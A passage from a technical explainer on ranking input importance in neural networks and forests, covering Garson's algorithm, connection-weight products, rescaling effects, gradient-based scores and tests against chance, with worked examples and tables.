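Only the connection-weight product is right. Neither sum inside the brackets can fall below −2 − 1 + 3 = 0, so relu never changes anything, and the output is

(2a + b + 3) − (2a − b + 3) = 2b.

Input a has no effect on the output. If a positive output means class 1, the label depends only on the sign of b, and the permutation importance of a is exactly zero. Summed weights and Garson's algorithm still rank a first, because a has a large effect on both hidden units and neither score accounts for the two effects cancelling. Kingston, Maier and Lambert make the same objection to Garson's algorithm in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*. Opposite effects through two hidden units should reduce an input's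 importance, but they increase it because the algorithm takes absolute values.

The example shows why conclusions drawn from the first layer alone need caution. *GRC-ProbNet* (2026) describes a classifier for heart disease whose inputs include seven measures of uncertainty. The first-layer weights for these measures averaged 0.0929 in size, compared with 0.0683 for all the features, and the paper concludes that the classifier had learned to use them. That may well be true, but input a in the worked example also has above-average weights. Shuffling the seven measures would have tested the claim directly.

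### Conflicting versions of Garson's algorithm

Many descriptions of Garson's algorithm include the output weights. In the source code for NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, the program multiplies each first-layer weight by the output weight of its hidden unit, then divides by the total of these products for that unit. But every product for one hidden unit contains the same output weight, so it cancels:

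|w(i, h)| × |v(h)| / (|w(1, h)| × |v(h)| + |w(2, h)| × |v(h)| + …) = |w(i, h)| / (|w(1, h)| + |w(2, h)| + …).

*Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* gives both the long formula and the simplified one. The result depends only on the first layer, although the procedure appears to use both layers.

In other papers, the output weights still affect the score. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* calculates the shares first and then multiplies them by the output weights. An input's score is therefore a weighted average of its shares, in which hidden units with large output weights count for more.

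Cancelling the output weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one hidden unit has weights of 3 for input a and 1 for input b, and an output weight of 1. Another has weights of 1 for a and 9 for b, but an output weight of only 0.01, so it hardly affects the output. The version that cancels the output weights averages a's shares of 75% and 10% to get 42.5%, which ranks b first. In the version that keeps the output weights, a's share is 74%, which ranks a first.

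Stranger formulas appear under Garson's name. *Fatigue Factor Assessment and Life Prediction of Concrete* prints the version that keeps the output weights but leaves out the absolute values. If the weights into a hidden unit are 2 and −1.9, they add to 0.1, and the "shares" become 20 and −19. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* has a formula with squared weights and no output weights. A reader who sees only "Garson's algorithm" in a methods section therefore can't be sure what the researchers computed.

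The choice matters less when each input's paths all push the output in the same direction. In *Day32* (csiu, 2017), a programmer recalculated scores from the weights of a network with three inputs and four hidden units, which Ibrahim had published in 2013. The first and third rows of this table come from the same weights.

| Score, as a share of the total | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed absolute weights | 13% | 64% | 23% |
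| Garson, output weights cancel | 18% | 57% | 25% |
| Garson, output weights kept | 12% | 65% | 23% |
| Connection-weight product | 10% | 69% | 21% |

All twelve paths through this network have positive products, so none cancel and every score gives the same ranking. The largest weights of x2 lead to the two hidden units with the largest output weights, so x2 gets its lowest score from the version of Garson's algorithm that treats all hidden units alike.

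### Why linear data favour the connection-weight product

If hidden units passed on their sums unchanged, the output would be

v(1) × (w(1, 1)x₁ + w(2, 1)x₂ + …) + v(2) × (w(1, 2)x₁ + w(2, 2)x₂ + …) + … + a constant.

Collecting the terms that contain x₁ gives it a coefficient of w(1, 1) × v(1) + w(1, 2) × v(2) + …, which is its connection-weight product. The products are therefore the coefficients of a linear network. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* also reads the contributions of features from these coefficients when the network is linear. If the inputs are also standardised and the network minimises squared error, the formula for linear models makes each input's permutation score twice the square of its product, so both scores give the same ranking.

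Relu units behave like this as long as their sums stay positive, which the constants of 3 ensure in the worked example. If both constants were 0, the hidden units would be relu(2a + b) and relu(2a − b). When a is 1, the output would still be 2b, but when a is −1, both units and the output would be 0 whatever b is. Input a would then determine whether b has any effect, but the connection-weight product for a would still be 0, because none of the scores uses the constants.

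The staircase lamp is a more extreme case. Let a and b be the positions of the two switches, 0 for down and 1 for up. A network with the hidden units relu(a − b) and relu(b − a), and output weights of 1 for both, always predicts the lamp correctly, since it outputs 1 when the switches differ and 0 when they match. The connection-weight product of a is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, and b's is also 0. A useless third input with a weight of 0.01 into one of the units would therefore rank above both switches. Summing the absolute weights gives each switch 2 and the useless input 0.01, and Garson's algorithm would also rank the switches far above the useless input.

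Here the positive and negative weight products cancel when summed, but the input still affects the output because only one of the two hidden units is active at a time. In the original worked example, both units are always active, so their effects do cancel. A comparison of the scores will therefore tend to favour the connection-weight product if the simulated relations are nearly linear, and may favour Garson's algorithm if they switch between rising and falling.

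### Tests of the scores

Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, compared seven ways of ranking the inputs of a network, including one based on weights. On real ecological data, they found that the weight-based method gave a sensible but not very stable ranking. With real data, however, nobody knows the correct ranking.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, simulated data with known relations between the inputs and the outcome. They trained networks on the data, ranked the inputs by each method and measured how similar each ranking was to the true one. The connection-weight product had an average similarity of 0.92. The other methods averaged between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, then the most common choice in ecology, did worst. Only the connection-weight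 product consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. The others identified only the first few important inputs, or none.

This result persuaded many people, and the NeuralNetTools manual cites it as a reason to prefer the connection-weight product. But Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argues that most such comparisons share methodological faults, and reports a new simulation designed to avoid them, in which Garson's algorithm did better than the product in every sample. Fischer was interested in nonlinear relations, where positive and negative products can wrongly cancel, and this may explain much of the disagreement. Neither study shows that one score is better for all networks.

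Other favourable tests of signed scores used linear relations. *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013), a post on the blog R is my friend, describes a test on 10,000 simulated cases with eight correlated inputs and an outcome that was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The blogger trained a network with eight hidden units and scored the inputs with a version of Garson's algorithm that keeps the signs. The scores closely matched the true coefficients. The blogger suggests repeating the exercise with squared terms and interactions, which would be a much harder test.

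The ranking can be poor even when the data are linear. Kingston and colleagues simulated a series in which each value depended on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, plus noise. They trained one network on only those three inputs, with no hidden units, and another on the previous 15 values, with two hidden units. The table gives the connection-weight products for five of the inputs. In the network without hidden units, the product is the input's weight.

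| Input | True coefficient | 3 inputs, no hidden units | 15 inputs, 2 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step earlier | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| 4 steps earlier | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| 9 steps earlier | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| 12 steps earlier | 0 | not included | 3.498 |
| 13 steps earlier | 0 | not included | 3.530 |

The small network recovered the true coefficients quite well. In the larger network, the two highest-scoring inputs had no effect on the series, although that network's typical prediction error was slightly lower, at 0.542 against 0.544 for the small one.

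Kingston and colleagues conclude that the larger network had learned the wrong relation and that its low error concealed this. It seems at least as likely that the products misdescribed the network. If inputs 12 and 13 had affected the output more than twice as much as any other input, the predictions should have been far worse, yet the outputs of the two networks almost coincided on a graph. The products may have been misleading because an S-shaped hidden unit is nearly flat when its sum is large, so large weights into it can have little effect on its output.

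### Several classes and several layers

A network that separates four chia genotypes usually has one output for each genotype. Summed absolute weights give a single ranking for all four, because they include only the weights between the inputs and the hidden layer. The version of Garson's algorithm in which the output weights cancel would also give the same result for every output, and the NeuralNetTools function doesn't accept networks with more than one output. The version that keeps the output weights gives a separate set of scores for each output.

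Connection-weight products also differ from one output to another. According to the NeuralNetTools manual entry *Variable importance using connection weights*, the function shows results for only the first output unless the user chooses another. Someone who ran it on a chia network could easily think the ranking for G1 applied to all four genotypes.

Looking at one output alone can also mislead, because the network predicts the class with the highest output. If protein had a product of 3 for all four genotypes, more protein would raise all four outputs equally and leave the predicted class unchanged, at least in a linear network. The difference between two outputs is more informative. If the product is 3 for G1 and 1 for G2, each standard deviation of extra protein raises G1's output by 2 more than G2's. A single ranking then requires combining the differences for all pairs of classes, as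 with the gaps between centroids.

With more hidden layers, summed absolute weights still use only the first. The connection-weight product extends naturally: multiply all the weights along each path from the input to the output, and add up the paths. For two hidden layers, this is the sum of

w(i, h) × u(h, k) × v(k)

over every unit h in the first hidden layer and every unit k in the second, where u(h, k) is the weight between them. A network with hidden layers of 5, 7 and 6 units has 210 paths from each input to an output, but multiplying the tables of weights together adds them all up quickly. The product now equals the input's true coefficient only if the units in every layer behave linearly.

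*Type 2 diabetes prediction without labs* uses the formula for two hidden layers. To make the scores more stable, it takes each feature's median score across 50 networks trained for each outcome. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* extends Garson's algorithm to two hidden layers instead. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes Gedeon's 1997 method for deep networks, which uses only the weights leading to the first two hidden layers but can still be slow for large networks.

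Some networks also have direct connections from the inputs to the output. According to the NeuralNetTools manual, the package adds these weights to the connection-weight products. In the published code, however, the function adds them only after storing the scores it returns, so they don't affect the ranking. Anyone with such a network would need to add them by hand.

### When weight scores are useful

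Weight-based scores can be calculated from a trained network without any data. A hospital that buys a trained network, for example, may receive the weights but not the patient records used to train it. It could still calculate a connection-weight product, but it would need labelled cases to calculate permutation importance.

They are also quick to compute. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) timed several methods on networks with up to 90 inputs and 100 hidden units. Garson's algorithm and the connection-weight product were the fastest, and their running time did not depend on the number of cases. Speed matters less for a small network, since shuffling 23 features among a few hundred seeds also takes little time.

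Pizarroso and colleagues also compared the scores on a network with five hidden units that classified iris flowers. For one species, the scores from both methods resembled measurements of how much the output changed when each input changed slightly. But they warn that connection-weight products depend heavily on the number of hidden units and the random starting weights. A SAS employee on SAS Communities, a forum for users of the company's software, advises against weight-based importance altogether because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model.

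The scores are easiest to defend when the network is small and its inputs are standardised. Without standardisation, the size of a weight depends on the input's units of measurement. For this reason, *engGNN* (2026), which describes another network for diagnosing disease from molecular data, standardises the inputs before training. With two or three hidden units, an analyst can also write out the whole formula, as in the worked example, and see whether any effects cancel.

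How well weight size reflects importance also depends on how the network is trained. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) compared the average size of each hidden unit's weights with the unit's contribution to performance. Units with large weights did not always make large contributions. The two measures agreed much better when training included an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and so pushes unneeded ones towards zero. The experiment concerned hidden units, but a similar penalty should help with inputs, because large weights on a useless input would increase the penalty without improving the predictions. In the worked example, an L1 penalty would push the weights of a to zero, since removing them leaves the output at 2b.

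## Neural networks: what the weights leave out

The size of a weight depends partly on things that don't affect the predictions, such as the unit of measurement. Suppose a network for the chia seeds takes length in centimetres and multiplies it by 2 on the way into a hidden unit, so a seed 0.2 centimetres long adds 0.4 to the unit's sum. If someone converts the network to metres, the length becomes 0.002 and the weight must be 200 to add the same 0.4. Every prediction stays the same, but the sum of the absolute weights for length becomes 100 times larger. The connection-weight product for length grows by the same factor, and length's share of the hidden units in Garson's algorithm grows too.

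Standardising the inputs before training avoids this problem. For a network trained on raw values, multiplying each input's weights by that input's standard deviation has the same effect.

If the network is instead retrained with length in metres, small training steps may never bring the weight for length near 200. The new network would then rely less on length than the old one, so a low score would be correct.

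### Rescaling a hidden unit

Standardising the inputs does not determine the scale of the hidden units. With relu, multiplying a unit's sum by 10 multiplies its output by 10. So multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights and its constant by 10, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, leaves the network's function unchanged.

Take a network with inputs *a* and *b* and two ReLU units, each with an outgoing weight of 1. The first unit has a weight of 3 for *a* and 1 for *b*, and the second has a weight of 1 for *a* and 2 for *b*. Rescaling the second unit by 10 changes its incoming weights to 10 and 20 and its outgoing weight to 0.1.

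| Score | Before: a, b | After: a, b |
|---|---|---|
| Summed absolute weights | 4, 3 | 13, 21 |
| Garson, output weights cancel | 54%, 46% | 54%, 46% |
| Garson, output weights kept | 54%, 46% | 71%, 29% |
| Connection-weight product | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |

Input b now ranks first by summed weights, although no prediction has changed. The version of Garson's algorithm that keeps the output weights also depends on the scale. Dividing the second unit's incoming weights by 10 instead would lower a's share to 37% and put b first by that measure too. Connection-weight products don't change, because the 10 and the 0.1 cancel along each path.

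Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so the scale of a unit isn't arbitrary. In the example, the squared weights of the second unit add up to 6 before rescaling and 500 afterwards, so the penalty strongly favours the original version. Among the rescaled versions, the penalty is smallest when each unit's squared incoming weights add up to its squared outgoing weight. With that scaling, the summed absolute weights are 2.4 for a and 1.9 for b.

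Without weight decay, the starting weights have a lasting influence. Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, cites a result that when a relu network without constant terms is trained in very small steps, the difference between the sum of a unit's squared incoming weights and the sum of its squared outgoing weights never changes. A unit whose incoming and outgoing weights start out unbalanced therefore stays unbalanced. In a network of S-shaped units, scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor generally changes the network's output, because multiplying the unit's sum by 10 does not multiply its output by 10.

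### Inputs that the network reads and then ignores

Even when no paths cancel, a large weight has no effect if its hidden unit is never active. Suppose input a lies between −1 and 1, and a hidden unit computes relu(5a − 10). Its sum is at most −5, so the unit always outputs zero. If its outgoing weight is 5, the path's connection-weight product is 25, but the path has no effect on any prediction. The weight scores don't reflect this because they leave out constants such as the −10. Each further hidden layer adds more units that can block a signal in this way.

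### What a low score can prove

Some conclusions from weights are nevertheless certain. At any given case, some relu units are active and pass on their sums, and the others output zero. Raising input i slightly therefore changes the output at a rate of

slope of input i = sum of w(i, h) × v(h) over the active units h.

The connection-weight product is the slope when all the units are active. Different cases activate different units, so the slope varies, but its size can never exceed the total with all the signs removed:

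size of slope ≤ |w(i, 1)| × |v(1)| + |w(i, 2)| × |v(2)| + …

The right-hand side limits how steeply the output can respond to the input anywhere, including outside the range of the data. Rescaling a hidden unit does not change this bound. If the bound is zero, the network does not use the input.

A large limit does not prove that an input affects the output. The limit for a is 4 in the network whose output simplifies to 2b, although a has no effect there, and it is 25 for the unit that never becomes active. A connection-weight product of zero does not prove that an input is unused either, as we saw in the staircase lamp example.

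A small limit can still be informative. Suppose a network with standardised inputs labels a seed G1 when its output is above zero, and the limit for fibre is 0.05. If standardised fibre ranges from −2 to 2, shuffling it changes the output by at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. Only seeds with an output within 0.2 of zero can get a different label. If 3% of held-out seeds are that close, the permutation importance of fibre cannot exceed 0.03.

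The same argument works for deeper networks, with the absolute products summed over every path from input to output. But the limit becomes looser as the number of paths grows. Suppose an input has 210 paths to the output, all with products of the same size but random signs. Their sum would typically be about 14 times the size of one product, because most of them cancel, while the limit would be 210 times.

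Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, use paths to bound how much a network's output can change when its weights change. They too chose paths because rescaling a hidden unit does not affect them.

### Penalties that remove whole inputs

Ordinary training hardly ever makes a weight exactly zero, so the guarantee for unused inputs rarely applies. Weight decay does not help, because reducing a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers the sum of squares by only 0.0001, and even a very slight benefit to the predictions outweighs that. An L1 penalty does set individual weights to zero, but an input with ten weights remains in use unless all ten are zero.

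The group lasso puts all the weights leaving an input into one group and adds the following penalty for each input:

λ × √(w(i, 1)² + w(i, 2)² + …).

The root is the length of the group, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An input with weights 3 and 4 has length 5 and penalty 5λ. Reducing a group's length from 0.01 to 0 lowers the penalty by 0.01λ, in proportion to the length rather than its square. If the input reduces the training error by less than λ per unit of length, removing it altogether is worthwhile.

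A common training method for this penalty shortens every group of weights by a fixed amount at each step, stopping at zero, much as nearest shrunken centroids does with its scores. If the amount is 1, a group with weights 3 and 4 shrinks to 2.4 and 3.2, while in a group with weights 0.3 and 0.4, both become 0.

The penalty has two weaknesses. First, in a relu network, dividing all the first-layer weights by 10 and multiplying the outgoing weights by 10 cuts the penalty by 90% without changing any predictions, so the later weights need a penalty too. Second, if two inputs are identical, the penalty does not favour either of them, so their ranking is arbitrary. For example, the total penalty is 5λ whether one copy has the weights 3 and 4 and the other has zero weights, or each copy has half of these weights and adds 2.5λ.

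*LassoNet* (2019) instead adds a direct connection from each input to the output. An input can have non-zero weights into the hidden units only while the weight on its direct connection is non-zero, so setting that weight to zero removes the input from the whole network. An analyst can rank the inputs by raising the penalty gradually and noting the order in which they drop out. The size of the direct weight is a poorer guide, since the hidden units can add to its effect or offset it.

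A selection method may keep the wrong inputs. *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls a method consistent if, given enough data, it almost certainly keeps every input that the outcome depends on and drops all the others. According to the paper, nobody had proved that the plain group lasso is consistent.

Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, proved that selection is consistent for a version of the group lasso that adjusts the penalty for each input. An analyst can set the penalties by training once with the ordinary group lasso, then training again with a heavier penalty on inputs whose groups of weights were short the first time. If the penalty is λ divided by the earlier length, an input with a length of 2 gets λ/2 and one with a length of 0.01 gets 100λ. The proof covers networks with one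 output, one hidden layer and the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function. It concerns which inputs stay in the network and does not guarantee that those inputs are ranked correctly.

### The average gradient outer product

First-layer weights can indicate an input's importance even without such penalties. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) found that training tends to give large weights to the inputs that most affect the output. They compared two tables of numbers, each with one row and one column per input.

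The first table comes from the slopes. The gradient of a network at one case is the list of its slopes, one for each input. For every pair of inputs i and j, multiply the two slopes and average the result over the cases:

G(i, j) = average of (slope of i × slope of j).

This table is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. Its diagonal contains each input's average squared slope, which is itself an importance score.

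The other table uses only the first-layer weights:

M(i, j) = w(i, 1) × w(j, 1) + w(i, 2) × w(j, 2) + …

The diagonal of M contains the sum of each input's squared weights, which is closely related to the sum of its absolute weights. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that M is proportional to G in a trained network. Other researchers call this the neural feature ansatz, and later versions allow M to be proportional to a power of G.

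Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, show exactly how the two tables differ. Let W be the table of first-layer weights, with one row per hidden unit, and Wᵀ the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Then

M = WᵀW and G = WᵀKW,

where K records how strongly each hidden unit's sum affects the output, and whether pairs of units reinforce or cancel each other. The weights of the first layer leave out K. If K were the identity table, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, every hidden unit would count equally and M and G would be the same.

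For cases that activate both units in the rescaling example, the slopes are 4 for a and 3 for b, so the diagonal entries of G are 16 and 9. Rescaling changes the diagonal entries of M from 10 and 5 to 109 and 401 but leaves G unchanged.

### How closely the weights followed the slopes

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data. The median correlation between the entries of M and G was above 0.85. On six image tasks, the correlation was between 0.95 and 0.998 for the first layer but fell as low as 0.60 in later layers. *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, the version of this work published in *Science* in 2024, reports supporting evidence from other kinds of network, including transformers.

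One ranking was also tested by changing the inputs. A network detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.8% accuracy, but both tables suggested that it relied on the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while doing the same with the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points. This supported the unexpected finding from the weights that the network relied heavily on the eyes.

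The starting weights in these experiments were unusually small. For the tabular tasks, the first-layer weights started with a standard deviation of 0.0001, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues subtracted them from the final weights before computing M. With 1,024 hidden units and a more ordinary standard deviation of 0.1, the squares of an input's starting weights add up to about 10, give or take 0.45 by chance. If training adds only 0.2 to a useful input's total, the ranking mostly reflects chance differences in the starting weights. With the smaller starting weights, the initial total is about 0.00001.

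Beaglehole and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment whose target was a sum of products of five inputs. When the starting weights were large, M stayed close to the identity table, so it scored all the inputs about equally, and it did not come to match G. Anyone who wants to rank inputs by their weights should therefore start training from small weights, or save the starting weights and subtract them from the trained ones.

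A high correlation also doesn't guarantee the same ranking, because a few dominant inputs can produce it even when the others are ranked differently. If three inputs have diagonal entries of 100, 2 and 1 in one table and 100, 1 and 2 in the other, the correlation is above 0.999 even though the last two inputs have swapped ranks.

### Limits found in 2025 and 2026

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the match is exact for some networks without nonlinear functions. In such a network with L layers of weights, M equals G to the power 1/L if training moves in very small steps and the layers start out balanced, meaning that the weights entering and leaving each hidden layer match in size and direction. With weight decay, the layers become balanced during training even if they don't start that way. When this equality holds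 for a network with one output, M and G both rank the inputs by the size of their coefficients.

In relu networks, M is not always proportional to a power of G. Tansley and colleagues give the example of a network that computes relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) with one hidden unit for each input. Its M is the identity matrix, but its G has non-zero entries off the diagonal because both slopes are 1 whenever both inputs are positive.

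This counterexample does not affect the ranking, since both tables give the two inputs equal diagonal entries. A useless hidden unit, which the paper adds for a different purpose, can change the ranking. If the unit has a weight of 5 for x₁, zero for x₂ and an outgoing weight of zero, the diagonal entries of M become 26 and 1, although the network still computes the same function. Weight decay would gradually remove such a unit, but a network trained without it could keep one.

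In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) trained a small network in which M and G were almost unrelated. The outcome was 0.02 × x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and the four inputs were 1, 1, 0 and 0, in that order, in all but about one in 100,000 cases. In those common cases, the outcome has a slope only in x₁ and x₂, so they dominate G. But the network needs much larger weights to compute x₃x₄ than 0.02 × x₁x₂, so x₃ and x₄ dominate M. The similarity between M and G was below 0.068, on a scale where 1 means that the tables are proportional.

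The weights are arguably the better guide in this example. Shuffling x₁ hardly matters, because almost every case has the same value of x₁ and the coefficient is small, but shuffling x₃ ruins the predictions for the rare cases in which x₃x₄ is large. If the network computes the formula exactly, shuffling x₃ adds several thousand times as much to the squared error as shuffling x₁. G reflects only the slopes at the cases, and for most cases the slope in x₃ is zero because x₄ is zero.

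Boix-Adsera and colleagues also derived a formula for what the weights do measure. Suppose training minimises the average error plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, and has reached a point where no small change helps. Then for each input

λ × (sum of squared weights of input i) = −average of (value of i × slope of the error in i).

The right-hand side is the rate at which the training error would fall if all the input's values were stretched slightly away from zero. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so an input's weights stay large only if they continue to reduce the error. In the same small network, the full table computed from this formula had a similarity of 0.994 with M.

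The error in the formula is the training error, so an input that helps the network memorise chance patterns in its training cases can also keep large weights and rank high. The formula holds only at the end of training. Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that its two sides were only weakly correlated for most of training, so it does not apply to a network whose training stopped early.

Nyström examines a weaker kind of agreement, in which M and G identify the same combinations of inputs but may weight them differently. Rescaling one hidden unit can create or destroy even this agreement without changing the function the network computes. Nyström concludes that the agreement depends on the layer and the scale, and that training does not always produce it.

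The AGOP can be computed for any model with slopes, without using the weights. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) studies kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training cases. Under certain conditions, the AGOP of the fitted model identifies the combinations of inputs that the outcome depends on, even when the model predicts poorly. An analyst who has the network and some cases can therefore compute G directly and has little reason to use M instead.

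### Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values

Gradients account for the constants, the later layers and the data, which the weights leave out. Computing them requires cases but no labels, and one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the inputs at once. The slopes at one case describe only that case, but averaging their squares or absolute values over the cases gives a ranking. The output of a forest or k-NN changes in jumps, so its slopes are zero almost everywhere and cannot be used to rank the inputs.

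An input can have a steep slope and still have little effect on the output, though. Tansley and colleagues consider functions such as 0.1 × cos(100x₁) + x₂. The cosine term changes the output by at most 0.1 in either direction, but it rises and falls so quickly that the average squared slope is about 50 for x₁, compared with 1 for x₂. If x₂ has a variance of 1, shuffling gives the opposite order, because shuffling x₁ adds 0.01 to the squared error and shuffling x₂ adds 2.

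A slope can also be zero for an input that has had a large effect. Suppose the output equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. For a case with x = 3 the slope is zero, although the output would have been 0 if x had been 0. Integrated gradients address this by following a straight line from a baseline case to the actual case, averaging each input's slope along the way, and multiplying that average by the change in the input. From a baseline of 0, the average slope is 1/3 and the change is 3, so x gets a credit of 1. The credits of all the inputs add up to the difference in output between the case and the baseline, which raw slopes do not do. The credits depend on the baseline, and with a baseline of x = 2, x would get a credit of 0.

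Shapley values divide credit between inputs that work together, and they can be used with any model. The method starts with none of the inputs known and reveals them one at a time, recording how much each changes the average prediction. It then averages these changes over every possible order. For the staircase lamp, the average prediction is 0.5 before either switch position is known. If the lamp is on, revealing the first switch leaves the average at 0.5 and revealing the second raises it to 1. Each switch comes second in half the orders, so each gets a credit of 0.25. Averaging the size of each input's credit over many cases gives a score for ranking the inputs.

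The exact calculation grows very quickly with the number of inputs. The 23 chia features form more than 8 million subsets, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample of them. Programs also need values for the inputs they have not yet revealed. Drawing those values independently of the revealed ones creates the same impossible combinations as shuffling. Drawing them from similar cases avoids that, but it can credit an input the network never uses, just because it is correlated with one the network does use.

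## Checking that a score stands above chance

Sorting scores always produces a ranking, even when every feature is useless. If someone replaced the 23 chia measurements with random numbers, one column would still come first, and a different one would probably come first in a new sample of seeds.

### Where the variation comes from

Scores depend on which seeds were sampled from the four genotypes. Permutation importance also depends on which values the shuffle assigns to which cases. Training a forest or a neural network adds further randomness, because each tree draws its cases and candidate features at random and the network starts from random weights. Centroid separation involves no shuffling or training, so it varies only with the sample.

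Suppose a test set has 120 cases, and shuffling a feature turns 10% of the labels from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The feature scores 0.05, but the standard error is 0.035, so chance could easily explain the score. With 1,200 test cases, the standard error would be 0.011. Averaging over a thousand shuffles of the same 120 cases reduces the variation due to shuffling, but not the variation due to which cases were in the test set.

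How much of this variation matters depends on the claim. Someone auditing a network that a hospital already uses should keep the network fixed and vary only the shuffle and the test cases. A biologist who claims that a protein helps to tell the genotypes apart needs a result that also holds across new seeds and training runs.

### A procedure for all three scores

The same checks work for permutation importance, centroid separation and summed absolute weights:

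1. Add a few noise features and see how high they rank. A good noise feature is a copy of a real one with its values shuffled among the cases, because it keeps the original's range and number of categories.
2. Remove the copies, shuffle the class labels among the cases, train the classifier again and compute every score. Do this several hundred times and note the highest score each time.
3. Restore the true labels. Train on many random halves of the cases, with a new random seed each time, and record every feature's score and rank.
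4. Report each score with an interval, and give joint ranks to features that often change places between runs.

Shuffled copies of features can also correct a biased score. *Variable Importance Scores* (Loh and Zhou, 2021) describes a version of impurity importance that subtracts the score of a feature's shuffled copy from the feature's own score. With a single copy, the result depends partly on chance, so Loh and Zhou averaged it over 100 runs. Many copies could make a k-NN classifier much less accurate by adding noise to its distances.

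The highest scores from step 2 give a threshold. Loh and Zhou's program, GUIDE, shuffles the outcome 300 times and bases its threshold on the level that the highest score exceeds in only 5% of the shuffles. If no feature is related to the outcome, the chance that at least one passes the threshold is about 5%. Testing 23 independent features separately at the 5% level would instead give a 69% chance of at least one false alarm.

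Using the same threshold for every feature is fair only if chance affects all their scores equally. GUIDE therefore divides each feature's score by its average score when the outcomes are shuffled. Permutation scores average about zero under shuffling, so the analyst can instead divide each one by its standard deviation across the shuffles.

A feature can pass the threshold without being important, because with enough patients even a slight association can be distinguished from chance. Loh and Zhou applied GUIDE to the records of 31,461 COVID-19 patients, and 17 of the 20 features passed as predictors of death in hospital. Another program with its own threshold kept only two features, diabetes and race.

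Shuffling labels also assumes that the cases are interchangeable. The chia seeds are not, because their protein values come from 24 batches of 50 seeds, so the labels should move between whole batches. If each batch has its own protein value and has seeds in both the training and the test data, a forest can still learn which shuffled label goes with each value, and protein would score high even though the labels are meaningless. Shuffling the labels seed by seed would hide this problem, because protein's score would fall to about zero.

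Step 3 uses random halves of the data set because the standard deviation of an average across such halves equals its standard error for the whole data set, so no rescaling is necessary. This holds approximately for scores that behave like averages. Drawing cases with replacement is riskier because copies of one case can end up in both the training and the test data.

Suppose the threshold is 0.02, and protein scores 0.13, fibre 0.06, ash 0.05 and hue 0.01. Protein ranks first in every run, but ash scores higher than fibre in 35% of them. The analyst should report protein as first, fibre and ash as joint second, and hue as indistinguishable from chance.

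### Forests and features with many categories

Some useless features are more likely than others to reach the top of a forest's ranking. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007), Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 120 cases with five features, none of them related to the class. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Impurity importance gave higher average scores to the continuous feature and to those with many categories. Permutation importance averaged close to zero for all five, but its scores varied most for the feature with 20 categories. That feature could therefore get a high score by chance in a single data set.

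The cause is the number of ways to split a feature. A tree can divide two categories into two groups in one way, four categories in seven ways and 20 categories in 524,287 ways. With so many possible splits, one will probably separate the training cases quite well by chance. Trees therefore test a feature with many categories more often and nearer the top, where shuffling it sends more cases down a different branch, so the accidental gains and losses in accuracy are larger.

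Strobl and colleagues changed how the trees in a random forest choose features and how their training cases are sampled. Each tree chooses a feature by the p-value of a test for association with the class, which accounts for the number of categories, and only then looks for the best split. Each tree also trains on 63.2% of the cases, drawn without replacement rather than with it, because repeated cases exaggerate any chance association in the data, especially for features with many categories.

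To see whether this helped, they made the two-category feature informative by setting the probability of one class to 0.5 minus some amount in the first category and 0.5 plus the same amount in the second. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which this feature got the highest raw permutation score.

| Shift in probability | Standard forest | Forest with both changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19.4% | 37.0% |
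| 0.10 | 41.3% | 72.9% |
| 0.15 | 70.1% | 94.3% |
| 0.20 | 92.8% | 99.4% |

For the weakest effect, the standard forest did no better than picking one of the five features at random. The changes also improved the predictions. At a shift of 0.20, where the lowest possible error is 30%, the modified forest mislabelled 33.8% of new cases, compared with 40.3% for the standard forest.

The modified forest can still be biased towards correlated features. Loh and Zhou simulated 1,000 data sets with 11 features and a numerical outcome unrelated to any of them. Both the standard and modified forests gave higher average permutation scores to three features that were correlated with each other. Conditional permutation removed this bias.

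### Tests for a forest's scores

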